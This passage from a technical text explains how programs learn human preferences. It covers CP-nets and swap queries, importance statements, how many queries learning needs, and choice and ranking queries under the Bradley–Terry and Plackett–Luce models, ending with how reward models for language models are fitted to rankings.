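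Chains like this settle 24 of the 28 pairs. A black suit with a red shirt is the best outfit, and an all-white outfit is the worst. In each of the four unsettled pairs, one outfit has a black jacket and white trousers, and the other has a white jacket and black trousers. No chain can connect them, because any chain would have to make the jacket or the trousers worse at some step.

How many pairs the swaps settle depends on how the attributes are connected. Boutilier and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat to fish as a main course. This diner wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, with white wine if the soup is fish and red wine if it is vegetable. Here is how that dinner compares with Susan's outfit and with three unconnected attributes:

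| Three attributes with two values each | Pairs settled by swaps, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| No attribute depends on another | 19 |
| Shirt depends on jacket and trousers | 24 |
| Soup depends on main course, wine depends on soup | 27 |

Dependence between attributes settles more pairs because some swaps then contain a trade-off. Susan's red shirt is right for a white jacket and white trousers. Changing the jacket to black makes the shirt wrong, but it still counts as an improvement because she prefers a black jacket whatever the shirt. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, getting a parent attribute right outweighs getting any one of its children right, though it doesn't necessarily outweigh two lower attributes. The only unsettled pair of dinners compares the less preferred main course with the right soup and wine to the preferred main course with the wrong soup and wine.

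When no attribute depends on another, one option dominates another only if it is at least as good on every attribute. For flats with ten independent yes-or-no attributes, correct answers to all 5,120 swaps would settle 3^10 − 2^10 = 58,025 pairs of flats, or 11% of all pairs.

### What swap answers determine

The CP-nets for Susan's outfit and the diner's meal are acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads from an attribute back to itself. Koriche and Zanuttini proved that in an acyclic CP-net, a single rule gives the answer to each swap. This is not obvious, because a roundabout chain might change several other attributes, change them back, and so connect two options that no rule compares directly.

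The proof rules this out. A chain between the two options of a swap needs to change only the swapped attribute and attributes above it in the graph. Suppose it changes some of those above. The highest attribute it changes has no parents that change, so its preferred value stays the same throughout. An improving swap can move it to that value but never back. Yet the two options have the same value for that attribute, so the chain would have to move it back.

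The full set of swap answers also determines the network. To find out whether the trousers are a parent of the shirt, a learner can compare the answers to two questions about the shirt that differ only in the trousers. With a black jacket, Susan chooses a red shirt if the trousers are black and a white shirt if they are white, so the trousers must be a parent. Changing the hat never affects her choice of shirt, so the hat is not a parent. Once the learner knows the parents, it can fill in the tables from the same answers. Koriche and Zanuttini showed that exactly one network of minimum size fits the answers.

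A learner can therefore use swaps to find out which value a person prefers and which other attributes that preference depends on. Alanazi and colleagues note that if a person's preferences fit a CP-net exactly, asking only about swaps loses no information about those preferences. The learner also doesn't need to ask about every swap, because each rule covers many of them.

The meaning of an answer depends on how the program asks the question. In learning theory, the usual question is "Do you prefer A to B?", and "no" may mean that the person prefers B or that they prefer neither. Koriche and Zanuttini give the example of Susan, who has no fixed preference between direct and indirect daytime flights because she sometimes likes to stretch her legs on the way. If the learner knows that every table is complete, it can treat "no" as a preference for the other option. Otherwise, it has to ask in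 both directions. A program that forces Susan to choose may record a preference she doesn't have.

### Using the network

Finding the best option in an acyclic CP-net is easy. The program starts with the attributes that have no parents, gives each its preferred value, and works down the graph. This still works if some values are unavailable. If Susan's black jacket is in the wash, the robot chooses the white jacket, then black trousers, and then a white shirt because the jacket and trousers differ.

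Testing whether one arbitrary option dominates another is harder, because the search for a chain of improving swaps can reach a dead end. Suppose the robot starts with a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the target is a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt. Changing the jacket and then the shirt reaches the target. But if the robot first changes the trousers to black, it can't reach the target, because no improving swap will make them white again.

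For two-valued attributes with at most one parent each, an algorithm by Boutilier and colleagues avoids dead ends and takes time proportional to the square of the number of attributes. With more parents, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every network. In some networks, the number of steps the chain needs may grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

Many applications need only a weaker test. A website that sorts flats for a customer only has to avoid placing a flat above one that dominates it. To order two flats, the program finds the attributes on which they differ but whose ancestors in the graph all match. If one flat has the better value on every such attribute, the program can safely put it first. If each flat is better on at least one, either order is consistent with what the customer has said. This check takes time proportional to the number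 of attributes.

### When the dependence runs both ways

Some preferences can't be represented by an acyclic CP-net. For example, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, describe a diner who prefers meat with red wine and fish with white wine. This diner's choice of wine depends on the food and the choice of food depends on the wine, so each is a parent of the other in the network.

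The diner's answers to all four swaps are consistent, but no single change can improve either meat with red wine or fish with white. Swaps don't show which of these two dinners the diner likes better. A program that improved a meal one attribute at a time would stop at whichever it reached first.

Researchers disagree about how much cyclic preferences matter. Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to think of natural examples in most areas, because a cycle implies that all its attributes are equally important. Goldsmith and colleagues see the wine example as evidence that acyclic networks can't capture human preferences even in some simple cases. However, some cyclic networks contradict themselves by implying that an option dominates itself. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that detecting such contradictions and testing dominance are both PSPACE-complete problems, which computer scientists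 believe are harder than NP-complete ones.

### Trade-offs between attributes

Suppose two people are looking for a flat, and both want a balcony and a parking space. A flat with only a balcony is written (1,0), and one with only parking is (0,1). The first person's utility is 3 for a balcony plus 1 for parking, and the second's is 1 for a balcony plus 3 for parking. The table compares their answers to every possible question, assuming they never make a mistake.

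| Question | Weights (3,1) | Weights (1,3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) or (0,0) | (1,0), by 3 to 0 | (1,0), by 1 to 0 |
| (1,1) or (0,1) | (1,1), by 4 to 1 | (1,1), by 4 to 3 |
| (0,1) or (0,0) | (0,1), by 1 to 0 | (0,1), by 3 to 0 |
| (1,1) or (1,0) | (1,1), by 4 to 3 | (1,1), by 4 to 1 |
| (1,1) or (0,0) | (1,1), by 4 to 0 | (1,1), by 4 to 0 |
| (1,0) or (0,1) | (1,0), by 3 to 1 | (0,1), by 3 to 1 |

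The first four questions are swaps, and anyone with two positive weights, including these two people, would give the same answers to them. The options in the last two questions differ in both attributes, but the two people disagree only on the choice between (1,0) and (0,1). If every affordable flat has either a balcony or parking but not both, a program that asks only swap queries has no basis for a recommendation.

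With noisy answers, however, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the first person would choose a balcony over no balcony more consistently than parking over no parking, and that the second would do the opposite. A learner could in principle estimate the weights by repeating the swaps often enough, provided the model is right about why answers vary. That assumption fails if someone always chooses the lower of two rents because numbers are easy to compare, even though a small difference in rent matters little to them. Asking each person to choose between the balcony and the parking space is more direct.

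### Asking which attribute matters more

Another solution is to let people say which attribute is more important. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) adds such statements to CP-nets and calls the result a TCP-net, where the T stands for trade-offs. Attribute X is more important than attribute Y if, whenever two options differ only in X and Y, the person prefers the one with the better value of X. This definition applies when neither attribute's preferred value depends on the other attribute.

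Brafman and colleagues use a version of the evening-dress example in which the jacket matters more than the trousers. The narrator's only clean clothes are a velvet suit with a black jacket and white trousers, and a silk suit with a white jacket and black trousers. His wife forbids him to mix the two fabrics. The original rules don't rank either suit above the other, because each has one black item. The velvet suit is preferred once the jacket matters more, because its jacket is the black item.

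This one statement settles three of the four pairs of outfits that the swaps left open. In the fourth, the outfit with the better jacket has the wrong shirt, and the other outfit has the right one.

Importance can also depend on the situation. A traveller who is giving a talk the next day might care more about the length of the journey than about the airline, but otherwise care more about the airline. A TCP-net stores this dependence in an additional table.

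For attributes with two values, a single comparison can give the same information as an importance statement. If someone prefers a flat with only a balcony to one with only parking, and each feature contributes a fixed amount to utility, the balcony has the larger weight. With three attributes, knowing their order of importance may not be enough to predict which option someone prefers. Weights of (4,2,1) and (4,3,2) put the attributes in the same order and give the same answers to every swap. But someone with the first set prefers (1,0,0) to (0,1,1), by 4 to 3, while someone with the second prefers (0,1,1), by 5 to 4. Brafman and colleagues limited their statements to pairs of attributes because they thought people would find larger groups unnatural to talk about.

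The definition of importance is also very strong when attributes have many values. If commuting time is more important than rent, then a commute one minute shorter justifies any increase in rent. Brafman and colleagues acknowledge that a traveller might accept a worse airline for a better departure time, but only if the airline isn't too much worse. To find out how much rent a balcony is worth, a program has to compare flats that differ in both attributes and try several differences in rent. If someone takes the balcony for an extra 50 euros a month but refuses it for an extra 100, its value to them is somewhere between those amounts.

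### Swaps that create implausible options

A swap query changes one attribute and keeps the rest fixed, which can produce an option that doesn't exist. The comparison that matters to the narrator, between the velvet and silk suits, isn't a swap because the suits differ in both jacket and trousers. Changing only one item mixes the fabrics, which he isn't allowed to do, so any chain of swaps between the two suits would pass through a forbidden outfit.

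The same problem arises when attributes normally vary together. Larger flats usually cost more, so someone offered twice the space for the same rent in the same street might suspect damp or a scam. Their answer would then also reflect that suspicion, and would reveal less about how much they value space. It can be hard to change only one attribute of a chatbot's answer, since adding a warning, for example, also makes the answer longer.

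A designer can tell people to assume that everything else is equal, but this works only if they ignore their suspicions. Omitting the implausible swaps avoids the problem but leaves gaps in the learner's tables. Some gaps are harmless, because the program will never have to choose a shirt for a suit that nobody can wear.

The designer can also combine attributes. If the jacket and trousers become a single attribute called "suit", with four colour combinations as its values, the choice between the velvet and silk suits counts as a swap. Brafman and colleagues point out that this technique can turn a TCP-net into an ordinary CP-net. However, it makes the table longer, because two attributes with five values each become one attribute with 25 values to put in order. The question is also no easier to answer, since the person still has to weigh a better jacket against better trousers.

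## How many swap queries a learner needs

A program could learn an acyclic CP-net by asking about every swap. Dave and Mouhoub built an interface that works roughly this way, described in *An Interactive System for Capturing Users' Qualitative Preferences in Recommender Systems* (2022). The user picks some garments and colours, then answers swap queries about the possible outfits. In the worst case, n attributes with two values each take n × 2^(n−1) answers, which is more than ten million for 20 attributes. Dave and Mouhoub leave reducing this number to future work, and suggest asking users which combinations to rule out.

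Most of those answers are redundant, but the program can't identify which swaps to skip until it has learned which attributes the rules depend on.

### Membership and equivalence queries

In learning theory, a membership query is a question about one example that the learner has chosen. Here the example is a pair of options, and the learner asks whether the person prefers the first to the second. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete hypothesis, here a whole CP-net. The person either confirms that it is correct or gives a counterexample, a pair of options for which the network is wrong.

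Few people could check a page of preference tables, so Koriche and Zanuttini suggest watching what the person does instead. Susan's robot picks an outfit using its current network, and if she doesn't like it, she changes one garment before leaving. The outfits before and after the change form a swap that contradicts the network, so her correction is a counterexample. The robot asks its membership queries the next morning, when she has more time. A program can also check its network against a record of past choices. With either method, the number of mistakes is at most the number of equivalence queries the algorithm needs in the worst case.

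Alanazi and colleagues are sceptical of equivalence queries because the only practical uses they know of, such as software verification, have another program give the answers. They also point out that an equivalence query tests predictions about every pair of options, whereas a shop only needs to find the product a customer likes best.

A lack of corrections is also weaker evidence than a confirmation. If the robot is wrong about which shirt goes with Susan's white jacket, the mistake does no harm and goes uncorrected as long as her black jacket is clean.

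### Why corrections alone are not enough

Koriche and Zanuttini proved that no algorithm can efficiently learn every acyclic CP-net from equivalence queries alone, even if every counterexample is a swap. "Efficiently" means that the number of queries grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of attributes and the size of the network.

The proof uses preferences that resemble a combination lock. Suppose flats have 1,024 yes-or-no attributes, one of which is a balcony. A person always likes ten of the other attributes. They want a balcony if the flat has all ten, and prefer not to have one otherwise. The program isn't told which ten attributes these are, and there are about 3.3 × 10^23 possible sets.

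If the program guesses a set, an adversary (an imaginary opponent who gives the least helpful answers) can reply with a flat that has only those ten features. The person doesn't want a balcony in that flat, so the guess is wrong. But the reply rules out only that set, because every other set includes a feature this flat lacks.

The program might instead guess that the person never wants a balcony. The adversary then replies with a flat that has all 1,023 other features. The person wants a balcony in that flat, but this would be true whichever ten features mattered, so the reply rules out no sets. More complicated guesses don't help much. Even if the program presents a table with a million rows, covering every combination of 20 features, the adversary can find a counterexample that rules out at most 184,756 sets. At that rate, the program could need more than 10^18 corrections.

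Susan corrects her robot because she needs something to wear, so it can't count on her corrections being as informative as examples from someone who wanted to help it learn. Membership queries solve this problem by letting the learner choose the examples.

### Finding a missing dependence

Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm combines the two kinds of query. The robot starts with an empty network and waits for Susan to correct it. If no rule covers the swap she made, the robot adds one and stores her outfit as an example of when the rule holds. If her correction contradicts an existing rule, that rule must depend on an attribute the robot has overlooked. The robot then compares the stored outfit, where the rule held, with the new one, where it failed. At least one difference between them must be responsible, and the robot finds one by binary search.

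Suppose the robot has learned only that Susan prefers a black jacket, and the white trousers are in the wash. The robot picks the black jacket and black trousers. It has no rule about shirts and happens to choose a white one. Susan swaps it for a red one, so the robot adds a rule that red shirts are better than white ones.

On another evening, only the white trousers are clean. The robot picks the black jacket, the white trousers and a red shirt, and Susan changes the shirt to white. This contradicts the new rule. The robot now has to find out which of the other garments affects her choice of shirt.

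The robot puts the attributes in the order coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt, shoes. Starting from the second evening's outfit, it replaces the coat, hat and jacket with those from the first evening and asks whether Susan would prefer a red shirt to a white one. She says no. The robot then also replaces the white trousers with the black ones and asks again, and she says yes. Only the trousers changed between the two questions, so her choice of shirt must depend on them. The robot now has one rule that Susan prefers a red shirt with black trousers and another that she prefers a white shirt with white trousers.

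The network is still wrong about the all-white suit. When the robot pairs that suit with a white shirt, Susan changes the shirt to red, and the robot identifies the jacket with another search of three questions. In this run, the robot needs six corrections to learn all six rules and five membership queries to find the two dependences. It may have to wait for some of the corrections, because if it has no rule for a combination of jacket and trousers but happens to pick the right shirt, Susan has nothing to correct and the robot doesn't learn the rule.

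In general, the algorithm needs at most:

- |N*| + 1 equivalence queries
- e⌈log2 n⌉ membership queries

N* is the smallest network that represents the person's preferences. Its size, |N*|, is the number of rules plus e, the number of arrows. The number of attributes is n, and the brackets mean rounding up.

The first limit holds because each counterexample reveals at least one new rule or arrow, and the algorithm never adds one that isn't in N*. The extra query confirms the final network. The second limit holds because each search finds one arrow, and halving a list of n attributes until one is left takes at most ⌈log2 n⌉ questions. Susan's network has six attributes, six rules and two arrows, so |N*| = 8, and the limits are 8 + 1 = 9 equivalence queries and 2 × 3 = 6 membership queries.

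Adding attributes that Susan doesn't care about adds very few queries. If outfits had 1,000 attributes instead of six, the limits would be 9 and 20. Koriche and Zanuttini call an algorithm like this attribute-efficient, because the number of queries depends mainly on the size of the network and only logarithmically on the total number of attributes.

The balcony puzzle also becomes manageable, needing at most 1,045 equivalence queries and 100 membership queries. Most of the corrections fill in the balcony's table, which has 1,024 rows even though one sentence can describe the preference. Writing tables more compactly would avoid this, but Koriche and Zanuttini showed that learning compact tables is at least as hard as a learning theory problem that had long been open at the time.

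Koriche and Zanuttini used only swaps as membership queries to make the questions easier. But the search creates new outfits by combining parts of two real ones, so it can produce the implausible options described earlier, such as a velvet jacket with silk trousers.

Koriche and Zanuttini's second algorithm can learn from ordinary choices as well as from swaps if the network is tree-structured, meaning each attribute has at most one parent. In their example, the robot lists three flights and Susan books the second, which differs from the first in ticket class and departure time. The robot then asks seven swap queries about each of these two attributes. Four test whether her preference depends on another attribute, and three identify which one. The robot learns a lot from one booking, but Susan has to answer 14 questions. For her whole flight network, which has four relevant attributes and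 three arrows, the limit is 25 membership queries.

### Learning without corrections

Alanazi and colleagues designed algorithms that use only membership queries. The simplest is for tree-structured networks whose attributes have two values. For each attribute, it asks the same swap query in two situations where all the other attributes have different values. If the person gives the same answer both times, the attribute has no parent, because changing a parent's value would have changed the answer. If the answers differ, a binary search finds the parent.

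In the dinner example, the diner's choice of soup depends on the main course, and the choice of wine depends on the soup. The program first asks which wine the diner prefers with a meat main course and fish soup, and the diner chooses white. It then asks about a fish main course with vegetable soup, and the diner chooses red. Either the main course or the soup could have caused the change, so the program asks about meat with vegetable soup. The diner chooses red again, so the soup must be wine's parent in the network. The program can learn the whole network in eight of the 12 possible questions.

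The savings are much larger with more attributes. The algorithm needs about 2n + e log2 n questions. For 16 attributes, this is at most 92, compared with 524,288 possible swaps. The number of questions doubles if the person may have no preference between some values, because the program then has to ask each question in both directions.

This method would fail on Susan's shirts. She wears a red shirt with an all-black suit and with an all-white one, so the first two answers would match and the program would conclude that her choice of shirt doesn't depend on anything. If an attribute can have up to k parents, the program has to test situations that include every combination of values for any k of the other attributes. Mathematicians call such a collection a universal set. For k = 2 and three other attributes, four situations are enough:

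| Jacket | Trousers | Hat | Shirt Susan prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Large | Red |
| Black | White | Small | White |
| White | Black | Small | White |
| White | White | Large | Red |

Any two of the first three columns contain all four combinations of their values. The first two rows have different answers and differ in trousers and hat, so the program asks about a black jacket, black trousers and a small hat. Susan chooses red, as in the first row, so the trousers are a parent. Next, the program looks only at the two rows with black trousers. Their answers still differ, and one more question identifies the jacket as the other parent. If an attribute can have at most two parents, the program is finished with the shirt after six questions.

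The number of situations needed grows roughly as 2^k log n, and the program has to go through them for each of the n attributes. For a fixed k, the total number of questions therefore grows roughly as n log n.

These algorithms aren't attribute-efficient, and Alanazi and colleagues explain why no algorithm can be if it uses only membership queries. If a person has no preferences, their network is empty, and a program that learns from corrections would never receive one. A program that uses only membership queries would still have to check every attribute, because any of them might matter. With 1,000 attributes, this takes at least 4,000 questions, even if the program knows that each attribute has at most one parent. Corrections make these checks unnecessary because they show which attributes a person cares about.

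### When answers are wrong or missing

The limits above assume that the person always answers correctly. Alanazi and colleagues also consider people who answer "I don't know" to some questions or get some wrong. Asking the same question again would get the same answer, so the program asks related questions and takes a majority vote, as in Jamieson and Nowak's method.

Suppose a learner is checking whether someone prefers a flat with a balcony to the same flat without one. It changes one other attribute in both flats, such as the floor or the type of heating, and asks again. With n attributes, it has n − 1 to choose from. At most k of these are parents of the balcony attribute, and changing any of the others leaves the correct answer unchanged.

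The vote works if the wrong or missing answers are spread out. With 20 attributes and at most two parents each, every swap has a group of 19 similar questions. The program can still learn the exact network if the person leaves at most 14 questions unanswered in each group. If they give wrong answers instead, the limit is six per group.

Wrong answers also take more questions to handle than missing ones. The program can detect a missing answer and take a vote only then, but because it can't detect wrong answers, it has to take a vote on every question. For a tree-structured network with 20 attributes, this raises the maximum number of questions from 135 to 2,565.

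A rule with k parents covers 2^(n−1−k) swaps, and if the person can answer none of them, the program cannot learn the rule. If an attribute depends on all the others, each of its rules covers only one swap, so a single missing answer prevents exact learning.

### The minimum number of questions

Alanazi and colleagues use two measures to determine how many questions any algorithm needs. The first is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which for CP-nets is the size of the largest set of swaps for which every combination of answers is possible. If such a set contains d swaps, it has 2^d possible combinations, so an algorithm that asks only yes-or-no questions needs at least d answers in the worst case. If the algorithm can also make equivalence queries, the minimum is log2(4/3) × d, or about 0.415d.

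For example, two yes-or-no attributes make four flats, and the four swaps between them form a ring. A person with acyclic preferences could give any combination of answers to three of the swaps. But some combinations of answers to all four would make each flat better than the previous one all the way round the ring, which violates transitivity, so the VC dimension is 3.

For n two-valued attributes, the largest set of swaps whose answers can occur in every combination has 2^n − 1 swaps. Any set of 2^n swaps between the 2^n options must include a ring, and a consistent person can't prefer each option in a ring to the next. The limit is reached when the attributes are put in order and each one depends on all those before it. Their preference tables then have 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 rows in total, and the person's preference in each row could go either way.

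If each attribute has at most k parents, the VC dimension is at least (n − k)2^k + 2^k − 1. The first k attributes in the order together contribute 2^k − 1 rows, and each of the others contributes 2^k. The table applies this bound to a person answering questions about 20 attributes. It assumes five seconds per answer, the upper end of the range of average times that Christiano and colleagues reported for short video clips.

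| Maximum number of parents | Answers needed in the worst case (at least) | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 | 39 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 75 | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 511 | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 11,263 | 16 hours |
| 19 | 1,048,575 | 61 days without a break |

Learning exact preferences is therefore practical only if each attribute depends on few others. A better algorithm can't remove this limit, because the person has to supply the contents of the tables.

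Alanazi and colleagues found that Koriche and Zanuttini's earlier estimate of the VC dimension is too high for networks with many parents. For seven attributes with no limit on parents, the estimate puts the VC dimension at 178 or more, but the true value is 127. The mistake affects the assessment of how close Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm comes to the theoretical minimum number of queries, but not the number it needs.

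The second measure is the teaching dimension. For a single network, this is the smallest number of answers that would rule out every other network under consideration. The teaching dimension of a group of networks is the largest of these numbers among its members. A program that uses only membership queries needs at least that many answers in the worst case, because fewer would leave more than one possible network.

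The simplest preferences can take the most swap queries to confirm. Suppose flats have ten yes-or-no attributes, and someone always wants a balcony. If there is no limit on the number of parents, any combination of the other nine attributes could be an exception, so the program has to ask about all 512 balcony swaps. If the person's other preferences are equally simple, it has to ask about all 5,120 swaps. The most complicated networks need only 1,023 answers, because their attributes already have as many parents as possible, which leaves no further dependences to rule out.

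Limiting the number of parents makes simple preferences much easier to confirm. If each attribute has at most one parent and the person always has a preference, the teaching dimension is 2n, or 20 for ten attributes. The algorithm for tree-structured networks needs at most about e log2 n more questions than this. But if a program assumes a limit and someone's preferences depend on more attributes than it allows, the program can finish with the wrong network and never ask the question that would have exposed the mistake.

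### Settling for an approximate network

A program can ask fewer questions if it doesn't need to learn the network exactly. Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith (2013) describe such a method in *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, and it isn't limited to swap queries. They conjecture that most human preferences depend on three to five other attributes, and they let the designer set the maximum.

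Their program first asks for a general preference about each attribute. A customer buying a guitar might say they usually prefer gold to red. The program then asks the customer to compare pairs of guitars that differ in colour and possibly in other ways. The customer can choose either guitar or say they have no preference.

After each answer, the program checks whether a table with no parents fits all the answers so far. If not, it tries one parent, then two, up to the maximum. If no table fits, it uses the customer's general preference. It accepts a table once enough relevant answers support it. After accepting a table for an attribute, it keeps that attribute the same in both options, so later pairs become more like swaps. In the guitar example, the program eventually learns that the customer prefers red only if the guitar is a light Fender.

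The program therefore always produces a network, but it may be the wrong one. A swap shows directly how someone feels about one attribute. But if someone prefers a light red Fender to a heavy gold Gibson, their choice could be due to weight, colour or brand, and the program needs other answers to tell these explanations apart.

Guerin and colleagues tested the method on simulated customers with randomly generated CP-nets. They took pairs of options that the customer's network could rank and checked whether the learned network ranked them the same way. These are the averages over 30 trials, for networks with about one arrow per attribute and a threshold of ten relevant answers per attribute:

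| Attributes | Same ranking | Opposite ranking | No ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 8 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| 12 | 65% | 2% | 34% |

The learned networks rarely contradicted the customer's preferences, but the larger ones often couldn't rank a pair. This is partly because the researchers compared options with a quick test that leaves some pairs undecided even when the network implies a preference. A shop could still use such a network to avoid bad recommendations, but it would often have no basis for choosing between two products.

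Asking more questions didn't always help. With 12 attributes, agreement rose from 57% to 65% when the researchers raised the threshold from five to ten answers per attribute, then fell to 42% at a threshold of 20. They attribute the drop to overfitting, and found that 8 to 14 answers per attribute often worked best.

They also tested what happens when the program's limit on parents is too low. In networks of seven attributes with up to five parents each, agreement was 90% when the program allowed five parents, 70% when it allowed four and 25% when it allowed one. The share of opposite rankings stayed between 2% and 4%, so almost all of the lost agreement came from pairs that the learned network could no longer rank.

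## Picking the best of several options and ranking them

A user who is shown k options can be asked to pick the best one (a best-of-k choice) or to rank them (a ranking query). A full ranking orders all k options, while a top-m ranking orders only the best m. A top-1 ranking is the same as a best-of-k choice.

An answer carries the most information when every possible answer is equally likely beforehand. With N possible answers, the maximum is log2 N bits. These are the maximums for a person looking at flats:

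| Query | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Pairs the answer settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the best of five | 5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Rank the top two of five | 20 | 4.3 | 7 |
| Rank the top three of five | 60 | 5.9 | 9 |
| Rank all five | 120 | 6.9 | 10 |

A full ranking of five options gives the order of all ten pairs but carries only 6.9 bits of information, because preferences are transitive and the order of some pairs follows from the order of others.

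If people never made mistakes, choosing the best of five flats could replace four pairwise comparisons, and ranking all five could replace up to seven. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared choices with rankings in two simulated tasks, driving a car and landing a spacecraft, using 25 queries per run. Rankings worked better than choices from the same number of options. Ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five, and the most information each answer can provide is also similar, at 2.6 bits for the ranking and 2.3 for the choice.

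### The Plackett–Luce model

To learn from noisy choices and rankings, a program needs to know how likely each answer is. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of options:

P(A is chosen from a set) = exp(u(A)) / (sum of exp(u) over all options in the set)

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For a ranking, the model assumes that the person chooses the best option, removes it, chooses the best of those left, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

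Suppose flats A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The values of exp(u) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The chance that the person puts A first is 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. The chance that they then choose B over C is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73.1%. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731, or 48.6%.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% |
| B, A, C | 21.6% |
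| A, C, B | 17.9% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% |
| B, C, A | 2.9% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% |

A comes before B in three of these rankings, whose probabilities add up to 73.1%. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same figure for a direct comparison of A and B, so under this model a ranking query and a pairwise comparison are equally reliable for any one pair.

The model can also be interpreted as noise in the person's impressions. Their impression of each flat is its utility plus a random error, and they rank the flats by these impressions. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the rankings have exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities.

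### How many queries larger sets save

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, asked whether showing more options helps a learner find a good one sooner. Their learner has n options and can show any k of them in each query. It only has to find a near-best option, meaning one that would beat the best in a direct comparison with a probability above 1/2 − ε, and it may fail with a probability of at most δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, it must have at least a 95% chance of finding an option that would beat the best one more than 40% of the time.

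They proved that if the person names only the winner, the number of queries in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

n/ε² × ln(1/δ)

The formula doesn't contain k. Pairwise comparisons need the same order of queries, so choosing from larger sets saves at most a constant factor in the worst case. Saha and Gopalan explain that a larger set tests more options at once, but a good option also has more rivals to beat before the learner notices it, and these two effects cancel out.

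One of their algorithms, Trace-the-Best, shows how this happens. It keeps a current favourite and shows it alongside k − 1 new options. It repeats this query 2k/ε² × ln(2n/δ) times, then replaces the favourite if another option has clearly beaten it. Larger sets mean fewer groups of options to test, but the algorithm has to repeat each query more often. With 100 options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it needs:

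- 99 groups × 3,318 repetitions, or about 328,000 queries, with pairs
- 11 groups × 16,588 repetitions, or about 182,000 queries, with sets of ten

Sets of ten reduce the number of queries by 44%, but people would have to look at almost three times as many options in total. Either number is far too high for one person. A website with many visitors could collect that many answers, but the model would treat all visitors as having the same utilities.

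The worst case is a set of nearly equal options, where each choice is mostly random. Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an answer reveals about small differences in utility, gives a rough idea of how much larger sets can add. By the formula in Lee and Oh (2026), *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification*, the total for a choice among k equally good options is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for a pair, 0.8 for five options and 0.99 for a hundred. By this measure, picking the best from a set of such options, whatever its size, reveals less than twice as much as a pairwise comparison.

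Ranking adds much more because it involves several choices. When five options are equally good, the successive choices contribute 0.8, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5. Ranking the top two reveals 1.9 times as much as naming the winner, and ranking the top three reveals 2.8 times as much. This agrees with another result by Saha and Gopalan, who proved that top-m rankings reduce the lower limit on queries by a factor of m:

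n/(mε²) × ln(1/δ)

They also designed algorithms that come within a logarithmic factor of this limit. The saving therefore comes from asking for more of the order rather than from showing more options. Saha and Gopalan showed in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) that the same is true for ranking all n options. Asking only for the winner gives essentially no improvement over pairs, while asking for top-m rankings reduces the number of queries by a factor of about m.

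#### Where the worst case doesn't apply

Larger sets help more when one option stands out. Suppose the best flat's utility is 4.6 higher than that of every other flat. It would win 99% of pairwise comparisons and still win 92% of choices from ten flats, so a few choices would rule out all nine rivals. If its lead were only 0.01, it would win about 10% of choices from ten, which is hard to tell from chance. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) gives an algorithm that uses fewer queries when the best option is easier to identify. When one option is far ahead of the rest, choices from k options can reduce the number of queries by a factor of up to about k, even if people name only the winner.

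The worst-case results also treat the options as unrelated, so an answer about one flat reveals nothing about a similar flat. If utility depends on d known features, every answer is evidence about all the options that share them. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, studied full rankings in this setting. After T rankings of K options each, their method guarantees that the learner's final decisions fall short of the best possible ones by at most about d/√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with pairs, rankings of eight options halve the guaranteed shortfall, or give the same guarantee with a quarter of the queries. They also proved that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of d/(K√T), which leaves open whether a better method could gain more from large sets.

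*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) likewise found in experiments that learners needed fewer queries when each answer ranked more options.

Features help with best-of-k choices too. Lee and Oh studied a shop that learns from customers' choices which set of products would earn the most money. The number of queries their method needs grows with d log N, where N is the number of products, so doubling N adds few queries. Choosing which products to show is difficult because 100 products form 4,950 pairs but more than 75 million sets of five. Lee and Oh avoid checking every set by turning the search into a standard optimisation problem. Software can stop the search early once it finds a set that is provably close to the best.

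None of these results accounts for how people's mistakes might change with the query. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that someone chooses between their fourth and fifth favourites as carefully as they would if they saw only those two. But a person who has already ranked three flats may stop paying attention, and larger sets take more time and effort. The theory also assumes that answers to a repeated query are independent, even though people may repeat their mistakes.

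### Two ways to learn from a ranking

A learner can fit utilities to a full ranking of k options by maximising the joint likelihood, which is the probability that the Plackett–Luce model gives to the whole ranking. Alternatively, it can split the ranking into its k(k − 1)/2 pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them as if the person had answered each pair separately.

To train the reward model for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank several responses to each prompt and used all the pairs implied by each ranking. Some later developers used the joint likelihood instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the early Starling models as an example.

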